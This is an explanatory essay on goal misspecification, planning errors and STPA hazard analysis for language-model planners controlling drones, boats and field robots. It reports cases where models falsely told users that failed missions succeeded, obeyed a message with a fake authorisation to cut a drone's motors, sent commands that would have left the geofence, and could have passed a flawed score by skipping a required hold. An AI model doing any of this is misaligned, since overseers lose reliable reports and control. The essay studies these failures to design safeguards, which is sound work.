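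A human planner fills in much of what a goal-setter leaves out. The water company's planner would keep the drone well away from the phone mast without being told, but nothing in the goal of minimising flight time would make software do the same. The mast stands on the direct line between the pumping station and the tank, which are 500 metres apart. A route that passes 50 metres to one side of the mast is about 510 metres long, so passing within a metre of the mast saves about 10 metres, or one second at 10 m/s. The manager would gladly accept the extra second to keep the drone away from the mast, but did not include that preference in the goal.

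The planner can choose anything the goal-setter doesn't specify. Language models fill many of these gaps sensibly because they were trained on a great deal of human writing, but the goal-setter can't tell in advance which gaps they will fill badly.

### Goal misspecification and planning errors

*Goal misspecification* means that the stated goal permits a result the person would not accept, or rules out one they would. In a *planning error*, the stated goal is right but the plan does not achieve it.

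A goal is misspecified when the plans that satisfy it as stated differ from the plans the person would accept if they understood the consequences. The route one metre from the mast satisfies the stated goal, but the person would not accept it. If the two sets of plans are the same and the software picks a plan outside them, it has made a planning error. A misspecified goal does no harm as long as the planner happens to choose a plan that is in both sets, so a company could use the same careless wording for months without trouble.

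In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026), Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot had gemma4:26b, a language model small enough to run on one PC, plan five missions for a small boat and five for an underwater vehicle. The plans had the correct destinations, but the model could not judge how long each movement should last. When the simulated vehicles followed the plans unchecked, none reached its destination, and only 40% of the underwater runs and 60% of the boat runs were free of collisions.

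After the researchers added a program that predicted each vehicle's motion and adjusted the length of each step, both vehicles reached every destination without a collision. In a second, more demanding simulator, the boat still avoided collisions but got within a metre of its destination in only 20% of trials.

A better model of the water helps with this kind of error, but it doesn't help when someone has sent the boat to the wrong turbine, because a more capable planner would only make the boat more likely to get there.

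### Five ways a goal can go wrong

People leave out constraints that seem too obvious to mention. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, asked vegetable farmers what they would tell a field robot to do. One wanted a row of seeds 300 feet long, but his field measured about 285 by 275 feet. A row parallel to the longer side would have ended at least 15 feet outside the field. He presumably took it for granted that the robot would stay inside.

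Other goals are ambiguously worded. One instruction in the same study was to take "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two at a point between them. A robot could follow any of these interpretations perfectly and still collect the wrong data.

A goal can also rely on a poor proxy, a measure that doesn't closely match what the person wants. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) asked language models to fly a simulated drone up to 20 metres, hold it there for about ten seconds and land. Their scoring program checked the height and whether the motors were off at the end, but not the length of the hold. All 110 flights passed, although the holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds and only 26 lasted between 8 and 12 seconds. Software that planned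 only to maximise this score could have skipped the hold and still passed. Ramos Silva and Burke point out this flaw and plan to score the duration in future.

When priorities conflict, planning software may decide which one to give up. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) asked four language models (GPT-5.3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-max) for a path whose turns were too wide for the permitted area. All four returned a path. Kimi K2.5 made the turn tighter, while Qwen3-max drew something close to a straight line. Someone who had chosen the turn radius because the vehicle could not turn more tightly might not notice the change. With the vaguest of three prompts, Kimi K2.5 drew a smooth quarter-turn that looked reasonable but never closed the loop. The researchers judged the paths by eye, so the results show what can happen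 but not how often.

Finally, a goal can go out of date. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a drone system in which a language model writes the whole mission at once, and the software calls it again only if a command fails. They acknowledge that this copes poorly with a moving target. Suppose the water company's manager asks for photographs of a car that is blocking the gate, and the driver then drives away. The *plan* is now out of date, but the drone could still fly to the empty gate because no command has failed. Software that tracked the car might instead follow it down the road. The *goal* would then be out of date, since the manager cared about the car only while it was blocking the gate.

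### Tests with drones and farm robots

Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, tested how often a language model could turn a written request into a working drone program. They ran five types of mission ten times each in simulation with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. They then added two rounds of checks, the first on the program's code and whether it matched the request, and the second on the simulated flight. After a failure, the model received an explanation and tried again, up to 15 attempts in all.

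The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Astu and colleagues used only the first round of checks.

| Mission | Successes without the checks | Successes with both checks | Failures the first check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Hit a building in 8 of 10 runs |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Started from the wrong edge in all 10 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | None reported |
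| Radio tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Wrong height or gaps in coverage in all 10 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | None reported |
| Total | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | |

Most of these look like planning errors. The farm survey was supposed to start from a particular edge, and the software had a description of the buildings. In the main experiment, the model wrote 293 programs, and 151 passed the first check. Simulation then exposed faults in 103 of those, which suggests that reading a program is a poor way to find out where a drone will go.

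The total of 44 may be too high, because it counts every program that the checks accepted as a success. The flight check used a language model and made mistakes. Experts judged 15 recorded flights and rejected 12, but the check had accepted 3 of those 12. Retrying increases the risk of accepting a bad program. If each bad program had an independent 25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, the total rose from 21 of 50 without the checks to 47 of 50 with them.

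Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested plans for a ground robot on 14 missions, five times each. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the plan, and another separately turned the same request into a logical specification. GPT-5 judged whether sample runs of the specification matched the request, and a formal checker then compared the specification with the plan. In total, 63 of 70 attempts succeeded. The successes were 24 of 25 for missions with exact wording, 19 of 25 for those with vaguer wording, and 20 of 20 for the farmers' own requests.

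Those 20 include five attempts at a 300-foot planting mission, apparently the one that did not fit in the field. The formal check could not catch this, because the request, the specification and the plan all had the same figure of 300 feet. The researchers found the problem because they had measured the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such a system also needs constraints that apply to every mission.

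Ramos Silva and Burke tried newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their main test covered 11 model configurations on simulated ArduPilot and PX4 drones, with five attempts at each mission. On the six ordinary missions, the models' success rates ranged from 76% to 100% on ArduPilot and from 60% to 100% on PX4. One safety mission was to fly the drone 50 kilometres north, far outside its geofence. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials, and the geofence software blocked the command in the other 62, so no drone left the permitted area.

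Across the whole study, which included some real flights, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In 62 of the 123, the model reported success to the person who had set the goal, so someone relying on those reports would have missed about half of the failures. In 30 of the 62, the model was repeating a false success message from the researchers' own software.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available by December 2026, which probably make fewer planning errors. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports that software using GPT-5 already found a workable way to control the machines in 91.4% of missions, and that in 87.9% the result also satisfied the written request. But success rates like these compare the result with what the person wrote, so they don't measure how often the person wrote the wrong thing. A better planner will not necessarily reduce those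 mistakes.

### Intent lost between people and programs

Even a complete goal can lose information as it passes between people and machines. *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2024) proposes using STPA to study how intent is passed along. It borrows a military description of a commander's intent, which includes the purpose, key tasks, desired end state and "expressives" such as urgency.

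One example is a chief executive who wants to hire someone to manage the company's data and make the company more competitive. He asks for three candidates within 30 days and keeps the final choice for himself. His staff hire a search firm and send it a draft job description and a list of criteria. The firm can easily learn the tasks and the deadline from his staff, but it may not learn that the hire is meant to make the company more competitive.

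A manager may want a drone to photograph a tank because a seam may be leaking. Planning software may turn this goal into waypoints and camera angles. If strong wind then leaves time for only half of the photographs, nothing in the stored plan shows which half includes the seam.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover in a chain loses 3% of the original intent, five handovers lose 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and it assumes that nobody recovers what was lost. It also assumes that intent is lost evenly, whereas in practice a handover might preserve every detail except an instruction to keep away from a school.

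Software can also lose part of a goal while replanning. In a test described in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026), a program reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting position. A replan had removed that robot from the list used to check arrivals, so the program checked only the remaining robots.

Later in the same run, the planner replaced a blocked destination with a free one nearby. This time another part of the software compared the robot's position with where it was supposed to be. The robot was 1.97 metres away, beyond the 0.5-metre tolerance, so the software did not continue. A fleet system should therefore keep the original request and compare the final result with it, even after several replans.

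### Four safeguards and what they miss

The two farm requests show how differently the usual safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Ambiguous tree readings | Row too long for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the person to clarify | Catches it if the software notices more than one meaning | Misses it if the farmer just confirms 300 feet |
| Restating the plan in plain words | Catches it if the farmer reads the restatement | Catches it only if the restatement includes where the row ends |
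| A standing constraint | Misses it, because every version is safe | Catches it if the stored boundary matches the field |
| Approval by a second person | Catches it if that person knows what the data is for | Catches it if that person knows or checks the field's length |

*Clarification* works best when the software can list the possible meanings. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026) describes a planner that asks the yes-or-no question expected to remove the most uncertainty. With three equally likely meanings, as in the tree example, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the planner asks "Do you want two readings of each tree?", a yes leaves only one meaning, and a no leaves two, or 1 bit of uncertainty. An average of ⅔ × 1 = 0.67 bits remains, so one question removes more than half of the uncertainty on average.

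But a planner's question helps only if the answer is right. In *OntoPlan* (2026), researchers told a household robot's planner to return some coffee cups to their original place, and it prompted for the location. The task failed when the planner received a fixed automatic reply and succeeded when a user named the kitchen. A drone planner might similarly ask whether the smoke ahead is safe to fly through, one of the sample questions in the drone study, and an operator could confidently give the wrong answer.

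*Restatement* can reveal a misunderstanding that the software did not detect. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system produced sample runs of the tree mission, and the judge, which was GPT-5 in these tests, rejected them because they showed the wrong interpretation. The system also allows a person to be the judge. Another language model can detect that a run doesn't fit the wording of a request, but if the request is ambiguous, only the person who wrote it knows what they meant.

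When the software restates a request, it should describe the consequences of the plan, as the operator's display does for the water company's return height, and not just reword the request. A farmer who wrongly believes a field is 300 feet long would accept "The robot will plant a 300-foot row" but would notice the problem if told "The row will end 15 feet outside your field."

A *standing constraint* is a limit that applies to every mission and cannot be overridden by the goal-setter. The best evidence for this safeguard comes from Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, in which the geofence blocked all 62 attempts to leave the area, whichever model sent the command. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) also argues that any action affecting a vehicle should still pass through the existing safety checks.

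A constraint can also create a hazard if it changes a command instead of rejecting it. Uysal and colleagues' system cancels a command that would cross the geofence, but changes a forbidden height to a permitted one. The drone could then pass closer to the mast than the planner intended, as with the water company's height limit. Rejecting the request and giving the reason would be safer, at least before take-off.

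Standing constraints cover only what somebody thought to include, so a geofence won't stop a drone from photographing the wrong tank inside it. They can also block legitimate missions, and then people loosen them. For a mission to find and fly to the nearest hospital, Ramos Silva and Burke widened the geofence from 1 kilometre to 15, although the hospitals were only one or two kilometres away. This was harmless in simulation, but a real company should not let the person who wants the mission finished change the geofence.

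*Approval by a second person* can catch problems that the other safeguards miss, because that person may know something the goal-setter and the software don't. But an operator can also approve a bad plan, or approve a good one too late, as in the multi-drone study. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system that waits for an operator to confirm each plan, and overstates the benefit by asserting that this completely removes the risk from the language model's errors.

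The approval also has to come from someone other than the program requesting the action. Ramos Silva and Burke's software required a confirmation code before it would cut a drone's motors. It rejected every forged code, but a language model could request a genuine one and use it. When the models received a message with a fake authorisation ordering them to cut the motors, Grok 4.20 did so in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and in none with it on.

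There is little evidence on how well human approvers judge plans. Experts reviewed three of Astu and colleagues' programs before a small drone flew them in an open field. All three flights succeeded, but that doesn't show whether the experts would have stopped a bad program. The 15 recorded flights are more informative, since the experts rejected three that the automatic check had accepted. However, they were judging completed simulated flights, and their own verdicts were the standard of correctness, so the comparison could not reveal their mistakes. An approver at the water company would usually see only a plan, and would need the manager's original request beside it to notice that the drone was going to the wrong tank.

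## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

Few companies can do everything that the four approaches recommend, because each second approver, extra person in the control structure or additional automatic check takes up somebody's time. The approaches disagree about whether a wider analysis finds hazards that a narrower one misses, where the analysis should stop, and whether checks on plans and settings make it unnecessary to analyse people.

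### Does a wider analysis find more hazards?

The most relevant comparison comes from a real flight test at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, where students were preparing to test software that flew one aircraft in formation with another. The aircraft it flew stood in for an unmanned one but carried two pilots, one to set up each manoeuvre and one to take over if necessary. The students wrote a safety plan in the usual Air Force way, by listing the hazards specific to the test, thinking of causes and choosing precautions. Montes wrote a second plan for the same test using STPA and, in part, STPA-RC, his own extension of it. He relied on the students' description of the project but did not read their precautions until he had finished.

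| | Students' plan | STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes or unsafe control actions | 3 | 392 |
| Precautions | 13 | 46 |
| Hours of work | About 10 | About 60 |

The students' and Montes's total numbers of precautions are not directly comparable, because Montes split some of the students' longer instructions into separate items. The number of new precautions is a better measure, and 28 of his 46 were new. Twelve of those were procedures for the flight, and 16 concerned planning, training or settings. For example, the radio link between the aircraft could drop out if ground staff mounted the radio pods on opposite sides, so he required the same side on both aircraft. He also noticed that the panel for entering the height gap between the aircraft needed an extra digit, and that a pilot who forgot it would enter 60 feet instead of 600.

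The students set a minimum height above the ground, a precaution Montes missed. He set limits only on height above sea level, although some routes passed near mountains.

The result is encouraging for STPA, but the two plans differed in more than the method. Montes spent six times as long as the students, and nobody knows what the students would have found with another 50 hours. He was also testing a format he had designed himself. Three of his precautions were already mentioned in passing elsewhere in the documents, and he only made them explicit requirements.

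The comparison also doesn't show that modelling planners finds more hazards. Apart from a small loop for maintenance staff, Montes's control structure contains only people and computers at work during the flight. He arrived at the 16 new precautions for planning, training and settings mainly by asking what could go wrong for those people and computers. If anything, this suggests that analysing the flight thoroughly can reveal a lot about planning.

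Montes then asked test professionals at Edwards which plan they preferred. Twelve volunteered and eight finished the survey, including three of the students. After an hour's briefing on STPA and half an hour with both plans, six of the eight found the STPA plan easier to understand, seven found it more informative and seven found it easier to put into practice.

Montes counted the 7–1 results as significant, but his statistical test is an approximation that works poorly with eight people. If all eight had chosen at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur in 18 of 256 cases, or 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The respondents also knew that Montes had written the STPA plan, and he ran the sessions himself. Even so, all three students preferred his plan to their own. The five more experienced testers were less sure, and on detailed questions about putting the methods into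 practice, they favoured the traditional plan almost as often as STPA.

A controlled experiment can at least give each method the same time limit. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 students to three groups. Each group used STPA, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees once each, on three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups had two hours for each analysis to list software safety requirements.

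| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The shares add up to 100%, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner apparently added the groups' lists together without removing duplicates. The 44% is therefore weak evidence of how many of the necessary requirements STPA found. The STPA groups also came close to the time limit and might have found more with more time. STPA took longer than FMEA but still produced roughly 10% more requirements per minute. However, the study compared nine lists written by beginners, and the systems they analysed had no planners or configurers.

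Another way to test a method is to see whether analysts can find a problem that really occurred without being told about it. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, describes such a blind test on an emergency cooling pump at a nuclear plant, which had a problem with its turbine's speed although no component had failed. Analysts using STPA identified the problem. The pump's controller could receive its enabling signal too early or too late, and then open the steam valve further when the turbine was already running too fast. One possible cause was a switch with the wrong setting, but the published list does not trace this back to the person who set it. This test is better evidence than a long list of findings, though it is a single case from one of the method's main proponents.

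A long list of risks is also less useful if the same analyst would write a different one a month later. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, compared STPA with two other methods meant for whole systems of people and machines. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability (whether the same analyst gets the same result twice) and validity (whether the result matches a reference analysis).

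In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals used Net-HARMS, one of the other two methods. Their separate results matched an expert analysis poorly, but their pooled results matched it significantly better. If the same is true of STPA, a company might gain more from a second analyst than from a larger diagram.

The debate over hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) rests more on argument than on measurement. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Her argument is a good reason to compare these tools with STPA, but it can't replace the comparison.

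None of these tests isolates hazards that come from planners, configurers or goal-setters, and none measures losses. Identifying a scenario prevents a loss only if the scenario would otherwise have happened, somebody acts on it and the remedy works. Montes ended up with 46 precautions for 392 unsafe control actions, so many of the actions evidently shared a precaution.

Testing directly whether a wider analysis reduces losses would take a very large number of flights. If it cut losses from one in 10,000 flights to one in 20,000, researchers would have to follow nearly half a million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

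### Where should the analysis stop?

An analyst could include anyone who can change the vehicle's stored behaviour, anyone whose error the operator cannot correct in time, or anyone with authority over the goal. The Global Hawk taxi accident is a useful test of these rules because the people who contributed to it ranged from software developers to managers.

| Group | Can change stored behaviour | Operator cannot correct the error in time | Has authority over the goal |
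|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planners | Included | Depends on the meaning of "correct" | Left out |
| Developers of the planning software | Included | Depends on the meaning of "correct" | Left out |
| Programme managers | Left out | Unclear | Included |

The first rule includes the people who could have kept 155 knots out of the plan, but leaves out the managers whose schedule overloaded the planners. On a large programme, it may also include dozens of people who have permission to change a setting but never do.

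The second rule makes sense only if being able to correct an error includes being able to notice it. Otherwise the rule would leave out the planners, because the crew could have corrected the planners' error by withholding the command to taxi, even though the crew did not know about the 155 knots. Even with that condition, the rule is hard to apply because its upper limit is unclear. An operator can't correct a bad budget during a flight either, so the analysis could extend to everyone who approved it.

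An analyst who used only the third rule might recommend a more realistic schedule without correcting the software, which could then enter 155 knots on another sloping taxiway.

Combining the approaches seems better. The analyst could start with the stored values that an operator could not notice and correct in time, find out who chose each one, and then go up one level to whoever sets that person's goals and deadlines. For the taxi accident, this would include the planners, the developers and the programme managers. Stopping after one level is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits Sheridan and Hennessy's observation that the reasons for a decision lie one level above it.

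Montes offers a much broader set of twelve questions for modelling a test organisation, including whether someone can influence money or staffing, enforces schedule pressure, defines procedures or modifies the system. The last question is whether an accident would affect the person, which could apply to almost anyone near a runway. He does not say how many yes answers would be enough to include someone. He limited the diagram in his own analysis to one operating phase, and he expected that real test planners would probably lack the time to start from the top of the organisation.

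He spent 40 of the 60 hours on the 392 unsafe control actions, or about six minutes each, which gives a rough estimate of the time needed to include more people. Suppose a drone company adds a planner, a configurer and a goal-setter to its analysis, with five commands each. If each command can be unsafe in four ways, that makes 60 more unsafe control actions and about six hours of work. This is too much for one roof inspection, but it seems reasonable for a company that flies the same route every week and can reuse the analysis.

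Harel (2026), in *STPD*, is more pessimistic about the effort required, because the number of possible states of a system grows exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Harel instead proposes defining a limited set of operating scenarios and having the system check, while it runs, that all its parts are following the same one. If the system cannot tell which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode. This could help with events that nobody foresaw, but it gives configurers the extra work of defining the scenarios and the safe mode in advance, and they can make mistakes in it.

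### Language models that draft the analysis

Software may be able to do some of the writing in an STPA analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a diagram of the control structure of an airliner's brakes, lists of losses and hazards, and some examples. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Judges familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios "correct and useful".

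The figure of 49 out of 50 is less impressive than it sounds. Raeisdanaei and colleagues do not state how many judges there were, whether they were independent of the project or how often they agreed. The list of hazards also included some from systems other than the airliner's brakes, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data.

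The judges rated all 22 scenarios correct and useful, even though the researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not pertain to the system or its environment. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings by noting that a loss scenario need not involve a particular unsafe control action. That is true, but the scenario should still involve the system under analysis. Without those 22, at most 27 of the 50 scenarios were useful for analysing the brakes.

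The published examples are also vague. In one, the autopilot malfunctions in flight and the aircraft gets too close to another. A judge could hardly call this wrong, but an engineer would not know from it what to change. In the first five scenarios, the cause is always a failure or error in equipment, and none mentions a person. The judges rated only what the model had written, so their ratings cannot show what it missed. The researchers acknowledge that the case study was very small and that the model may have seen the published example during training. They also report that in two earlier studies, about half or less of the output was correct.

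Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, deal with omissions more directly. Their software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must either fill the slot or explain why the combination does not apply. With models from five companies, they got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

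However, the language model also writes the control structure. If the model leaves out the configurer, the finished table has no slots for the configurer's commands but still looks complete.

The quality of the entries is also hard to judge. Tetteh and colleagues relied mainly on software that searched the text for particular wording. When they used a language model to assess the text as a cross-check, its results agreed only weakly with the search results (*kappa* = 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

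Newer models probably write better scenarios than GPT-4o did, and using them to draft entries seems sensible. But someone who knows the company should decide whom to include, because a model given only a technical diagram of a drone has no information about, for example, a contractor in another city who writes the routes.

### Can checks replace the analysis of people?

Repeating a check takes much less effort than repeating an analysis, so the case for studying people depends largely on what checks would miss. The table covers the six patterns that recurred in the earlier accidents.

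| Pattern | Could a check catch the error? | What its author would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The error is in a safeguard | Yes, by testing the safeguard as well as the normal run | Which safeguards exist and when they act |
| Someone does an unusual job with familiar tools | Sometimes | What is different about this job |
| An existing check does not cover the error | Yes, by extending the check | What the check leaves out |
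| The operator cannot see or undo the error | Yes, before launch | Which values would be safe |
| People are short of time | It may catch the resulting mistakes but not the shortage | Who sets the deadlines |
| The equipment follows a bad instruction | Yes, by examining what the instruction would do | What result people want |

A simple limit on taxi speed would have been a sufficient check in the Global Hawk taxi accident, and writing it would have required very little knowledge.

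Harel describes a similar case from Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the unit and changed its stored position from the target's location to its own. A rule against targeting the user's own position would have caught this, even if nobody knew that replacing the battery reset the unit. One advantage of checks is that they can sometimes prevent an accident whose cause their authors did not predict.

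The Ariane flight was very different. Whoever wrote a check would have needed someone to tell them that this mission was an exception, so the company would still have had to work out who needed which information.

It is hard to know which of these cases is more typical. Thomas cites three earlier works for the claim that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements. He also quotes Joseph Miller, a car engineer, who blames recalls mostly on missed or unverified requirements, or on missed interactions with a supplier. A check could help with unverified requirements but not with missing ones. Neither source is about mission planning, where the proportions may differ.

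Software could have blocked any thruster settings from being sent to Hitomi without a simulation result, but only if its author had realised that people might skip the simulation.

In other cases, checking files would not reveal the hazard. The officials at Nellis sent a valid termination code. In the formation test, the pilot of the lead aircraft could press a button to request a new position but got no clear indication that the other aircraft had received the request. Montes found this problem by asking what feedback the pilot had, and required the two crews to confirm each request by radio.

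Either approach could have caught the missing digit in the same test. The plan called for a gap of at least 200 feet in formation, so software that rejected anything smaller would have stopped an entry of 60 feet. It would still have accepted 200 feet for a rejoin, which needed 500, unless it also checked which manoeuvre came next. Montes examined how the pilot entered the number and found out why the mistake was likely. His precaution was to have the pilot read the entry aloud, which is weaker than an automatic check because people can forget. But with only an automatic check, pilots would keep making the same mistake until somebody changed the panel.
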